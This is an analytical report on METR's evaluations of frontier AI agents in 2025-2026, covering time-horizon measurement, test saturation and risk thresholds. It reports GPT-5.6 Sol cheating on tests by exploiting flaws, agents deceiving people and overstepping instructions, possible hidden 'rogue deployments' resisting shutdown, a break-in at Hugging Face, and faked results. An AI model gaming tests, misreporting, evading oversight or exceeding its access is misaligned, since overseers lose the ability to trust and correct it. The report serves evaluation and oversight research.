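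Real work is messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or mistakes that can't be undone. Each additional point lowered the success rate about 8 percentage points below what the task's length would predict. METR's tasks averaged 3.2 points and none exceeded 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Performance improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, so messiness seems to lower the time horizon without slowing its growth, at least within the range METR tested.

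The time horizon also depends on how familiar the human is with the work. When METR had people fix real problems in its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the staff's. A two-hour horizon therefore means roughly the work a capable newcomer does in two hours, which an insider might do in minutes.

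### From hours to a dangerous capability

A developer with an if-then commitment still needs to know which horizon is dangerous. David Rein, a co-author of the paper, explained in AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview, that METR concentrates on software partly because some of its main threat models depend heavily on skill in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. The choice was also practical, he said, because developers focus on these fields and the results are easy to check automatically. A rising horizon is thus evidence about hacking or self-replication, but it doesn't show how long the horizon must be before either becomes possible.

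Kwa and colleagues chose the one-month threshold partly because new employees start to be useful after about a month, and partly because Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had argued that an AI able to match experts who are given a month could found companies and make scientific discoveries. They found it intuitive that such a system might also be capable of catastrophic harm, which is a reason to worry about a one-month horizon but doesn't imply that shorter ones are safe.

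METR came closest to connecting time horizons with particular dangers in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It considered AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold and AI that can acquire resources and evade shutdown on its own. Since both dangers could arise before a model's release, METR tried to estimate an upper limit on the time horizons of models OpenAI might develop over the next six months. It simulated many plausible growth rates and starting horizons, and moved the starting point back 60 days in case OpenAI had used a similar model internally before release. The 97.5th percentile of the results, which METR took as the worst case, was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours.

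METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be insufficient for either danger. Agents at that level would still fail at least half the time on tasks such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it, and METR had seen agents that could solve hour-long programming problems make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. In METR's trial earlier that year, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete their work when they were allowed to use AI tools. METR called that kind of trial a promising way to get early warning of automated AI research, and it measures the danger more directly than a horizon can.

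The November judgement is reasonable, but it depends on METR's experience of how agents behave outside tests. METR had no experiment showing where between 20 hours and one month the danger begins. It had been making projections for only about eight months, and it assumed no exceptional breakthrough or increase in compute. Some of the evidence came from OpenAI's confidential statements, which METR had not verified.

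In 2025, the best models passed a time horizon of one hour, the conservative safety bound in METR's 2024 protocol. The two horizons aren't directly comparable, since the 2025 one comes from a curve fitted to results on different tasks. Still, in less than two years, METR raised the level at which it would call a model low-risk by a factor of about twenty, relying mostly on its own judgement.

The 50% horizon may also be the wrong one to watch, because the useful success rate depends on the danger. A thief who can run a stolen model many times might need it to succeed only once in ten attempts, the rate Barnes had favoured in 2023. With the average slope of 0.6, the 10% horizon is nearly 13 times the 50% horizon, which would put o3's 10% horizon at about 23 hours. This figure is rough because METR's curve has too few parameters to fit its ends separately. Retrying also has limited value, because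 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. An agent trying to survive on its own while hiding from the authorities would need much higher reliability than the thief's model.

METR had no comparable link for bioweapons. It excluded misuse and biological weapons from the November report, and none of its software tasks tests whether a model can guide a novice through laboratory work. OpenAI's "on the cusp" warning came in February 2025, when the best measured horizon was about an hour. A developer tracking only how far the horizon was from 167 hours would have thought it had years left. In its July 2025 follow-up, METR listed dangerous-capability benchmarks among possible future experiments, naming CVE-Bench, which covers software vulnerabilities,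 and ProtocolQA, which covers laboratory protocols.

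## 2026: the tests reach their limit

Testers call a test saturated when a model passes nearly all of it, because the test can then no longer register improvement. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, but in its progress report for December to February it wrote that "even the expanded 1.1 suite is now nearly saturated" and that measuring stronger models would require longer tasks.

### Saturation and the 16-hour limit

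Testers need plenty of tasks that a model sometimes fails in order to estimate where its fitted success curve crosses 50%. Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR has none longer than 30 hours. Once a model passes most of the eight-hour tasks, its horizon depends on a handful of results and on the assumed shape of the curve.

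A mistake in METR's statistical model showed how much the curve's shape affects the horizon. Until 3 March, the fitting procedure penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve tends to give a longer horizon because it reaches 50% at a longer task length. After METR corrected the mistake, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12, according to Metavert.

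In a note dated 20 March, METR recalculated the time horizon of Opus 4.6 using other reasonable analysis choices. When it altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. This happened because a few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and moved its crossing point towards longer tasks. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done so well on a few machine learning research problems. Errors in the human completion times may also have inflated the figure, and METR thought correcting for them could reduce it by 25 to 40%.

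Most of these adjustments shorten the horizon, so a developer who ignored them would err on the side of caution. But the tasks can't measure how far a much stronger model exceeds their difficulty. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from about 5 to 61 hours, and METR considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of its modelling choices.

On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its horizon page, with a notice that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The estimate was about 17 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. At METR's updated doubling time of 129 days for models since 2023, a developer would have 18 months before horizons reached one month of human work if the model's horizon were at the bottom of that interval, and less than seven months if it were at the top.

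In November 2025, METR judged that agents were still too weak to be dangerous, but that judgement applied only to agents with time horizons of up to 20 hours. Six months later, METR could no longer use its tasks to determine whether a model's horizon was below 20 hours or well above.

METR's short-range projection from the same November did better, at least for OpenAI, the only company it covered. Its worst case was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR measured 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4, released in March. But Mythos Preview, another company's model, exceeded the worst case in April, so the projection would have been a poor guide to the industry as a whole.

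On 6 October, when Metavert read the data behind METR's horizon page, the last logged update was still that of 8 May. METR's home page listed no newer set of tasks on 5 December, and a heading there reads that capabilities relevant to AI research are "improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". That is METR's plainest public answer to whether evaluation has kept pace. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes someone at METR as writing that "we're struggling to build benchmarks fast enough". Longer tasks take a lot of specialists' time, because a single timed attempt at a one-month task takes a month and METR normally wants several attempts.

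### GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5

Metavert reports that METR could not measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated, a problem on top of the lack of long tasks. METR's summary of 26 June confirms this. The model sometimes gained credit by exploiting flaws in the tests or breaking the rules of a task instead of doing the work. METR (2026) detected this more often than with any other public model it had tested on its standard agent, and the horizon estimate depends almost entirely on how testers count those attempts. The last column applies the 129-day doubling time to each estimate.

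| Cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Time left to a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | 16 months |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | 5 months |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | None |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

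It nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That is a reasonable estimate, but the trend is weak protection against surprise, because using it assumes that the new model hasn't jumped ahead. Only the benchmark scores could have revealed a jump between tests, which Barnes had worried about in 2023.

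METR also changed its view of what counts as a warning sign. It was somewhat reassured that the model's misconduct was overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it, which suggested that the company would catch worse tendencies too. If future models misbehave much less, METR may become more concerned, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. Under the 2023 proposal, a developer that saw no signs of danger could continue. By METR's reasoning in 2026, a model with a clean record could be safe or could be good at hiding its faults, and testers can't tell which before release without deep access to the company's internal systems.

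OpenAI had to approve the published summary. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions, but that the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic and published a summary on 22 September, according to its *Updates*. Two weeks later, METR's horizon page still had no estimate for the model. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluation came before deployment but after the company had built the model.

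### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's Frontier Risk Report of 19 May relies much less on a single score. It examines whether AI agents working inside a company could deliberately cause harm there, considering their means (what they can do), motive (why they might try it) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* records that the companies could decide which of their confidential evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

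To assess the agents' means, METR combined six benchmarks with eight open-ended challenges and information about how the companies use agents. It found that when progress is easy to check, agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks. In MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with the research group Epoch AI, agents rebuild complex programs without seeing the original code, and they rebuilt some that would take a person weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. The report's horizon for the best public models was 12 hours, but agents also completed much longer projects, which is a good reason not to read a horizon as a limit on everything an agent can do.

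On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months".

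That last sentence is a warning about the future, but it includes no date and no measurement that would show the change had arrived. The rest describes the risk between 16 February and 16 March, two months before publication. Looking inside the companies does meet METR's 2025 objection to tests tied to release, because it covers models the public doesn't yet have. METR also proposes to repeat the exercise periodically, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists another for August to October. At a doubling time of 129 days, horizons would grow about 2.7-fold over the six months between the two exercises.

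### How fast AI speeds up AI research

METR had hoped in 2025 that trials of developers' productivity would give early warning of automated AI research. By February 2026, it considered that method unreliable. Some developers had declined to join its follow-up study, or had kept certain work out of it, because they expected AI to speed that work up. Others were running agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on each task was no longer a good measure of how much they got done. METR thought that recent models sped developers up substantially, and probably by more than the raw data showed. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, so such trials are likely to understate its effect more as that effect grows.

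Surveys avoid that difficulty. Between February and April, METR asked 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers how they use AI tools at work. A single survey describes present use, but repeated surveys could show research speeding up before AI fully automates it. However, people judge their own speed badly, a point METR made against Anthropic in May.

Anthropic's February risk report had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Anthropic's models had saturated most of its tests of autonomy too, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%. Five people initially gave a different answer, and Anthropic followed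 up with them individually. In the end, 15 of the 16 chose "unlikely" and one never answered directly.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low but finds that Anthropic's evidence doesn't establish this. METR objects that an answer of "below 50%" is consistent with a very large risk. It also argues that ruling out full automation isn't enough, because AI that ran every experiment while people chose the direction could still speed up progress enormously.

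METR based its own agreement partly on its test results and partly on the months that Opus 4.6 had been in public use without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of science. Public use provides good evidence about Opus 4.6, but such evidence isn't available before a model's release. The review also excluded Mythos Preview, the more capable model whose time horizon METR published on the same day. To get earlier signs, METR recommended that Anthropic report "more leading indicators", such as algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on the various inputs to AI research.

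On 5 November, METR published a review of the same section in Anthropic's August report. Its home page also lists an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October. Both cover a period that had already passed, so they describe recent risk. They could provide warning if METR repeats them often enough to detect a speed-up in research while the speed-up is still small.

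Some of METR's work looks further ahead. One of its researchers published a simple model of when AI might automate nearly all AI research, and others simulated working with models that can do 200-hour tasks. These are forecasts and need measurements to correct them.

### Incidents, and a weaker promise to pause

In early 2025, Painter had suggested that companies might one day have to base their limits partly on incident reports. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR urged companies to track such events systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*. Those researchers would need to run the models involved and analyse their training data. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which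 agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

Painter, now METR's president, gave written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September. METR says the testimony covers the Hugging Face incident, patterns of risk from AI agents across the industry, and "how to better anticipate future AI agent incidents". Small incidents can be early warnings of larger ones if investigators find a common cause. In May, METR had found that agents routinely overstep their instructions on hard tasks. That finding gave some warning of this sort of behaviour, but not of when it would reach another company's systems.

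How much notice a developer needs depends on how it plans to respond. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. The February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaces the automatic stop at a threshold with more flexible responses. An Anthropic executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". METR's list of updates contains no statement on the change.

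Anthropic said it made the revision because of competition, not the quality of the tests, but the revision makes that quality matter more. A developer that may keep building more capable models can't count on a pause to make up for a short warning, so it has to detect the danger early enough to finish its protections while its models continue to improve.

### How much notice the trend gave

Lee's April 2026 article, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, ran under the line "The most famous chart in AI might be obsolete soon". The complaint about a safety policy would be that METR's measure worked while models were too weak to be very dangerous and failed as they approached the level that mattered. Saturation alone doesn't prove this, since testers can always write harder tasks. The complaint is stronger because METR knew in 2024 that its long tasks were scarce, and by 2026 models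 were outgrowing them faster than METR could replace them.

One defence of METR is that developers already had warning from the trend by then. In 2025, METR told them that month-long horizons were likely around 2029 and that growth might be speeding up. Anyone who took this seriously should not have been surprised by agents that could do a day's work in 2026. Extrapolating from o3's 110-minute horizon in April 2025 at the recent doubling time of 131 days gives nearly 13 hours a year later, close to what METR measured for Opus 4.6 and within the interval for Mythos Preview. The long-run doubling time of 207 days gives only about 6 hours, which is below the Mythos Preview interval.

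So developers did get warning from the trend, but less than METR's main forecast implied. Metavert projects from the current rate that models will reach month-long tasks by mid-2027. If that is right, developers had a little over two years after the trend was published, instead of four. The projection assumes that growth will stay at its recent pace, and the existing tasks can't show whether it has.

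Company-wide assessments, surveys and incident investigations can still reveal dangers that a time horizon misses, such as agents that deceive their users. But most of them find a problem after it has appeared inside a company, and METR needs the companies' cooperation to carry them out. The leading indicators METR asked Anthropic for in May would give earlier notice, but they also depend on data that the companies hold.
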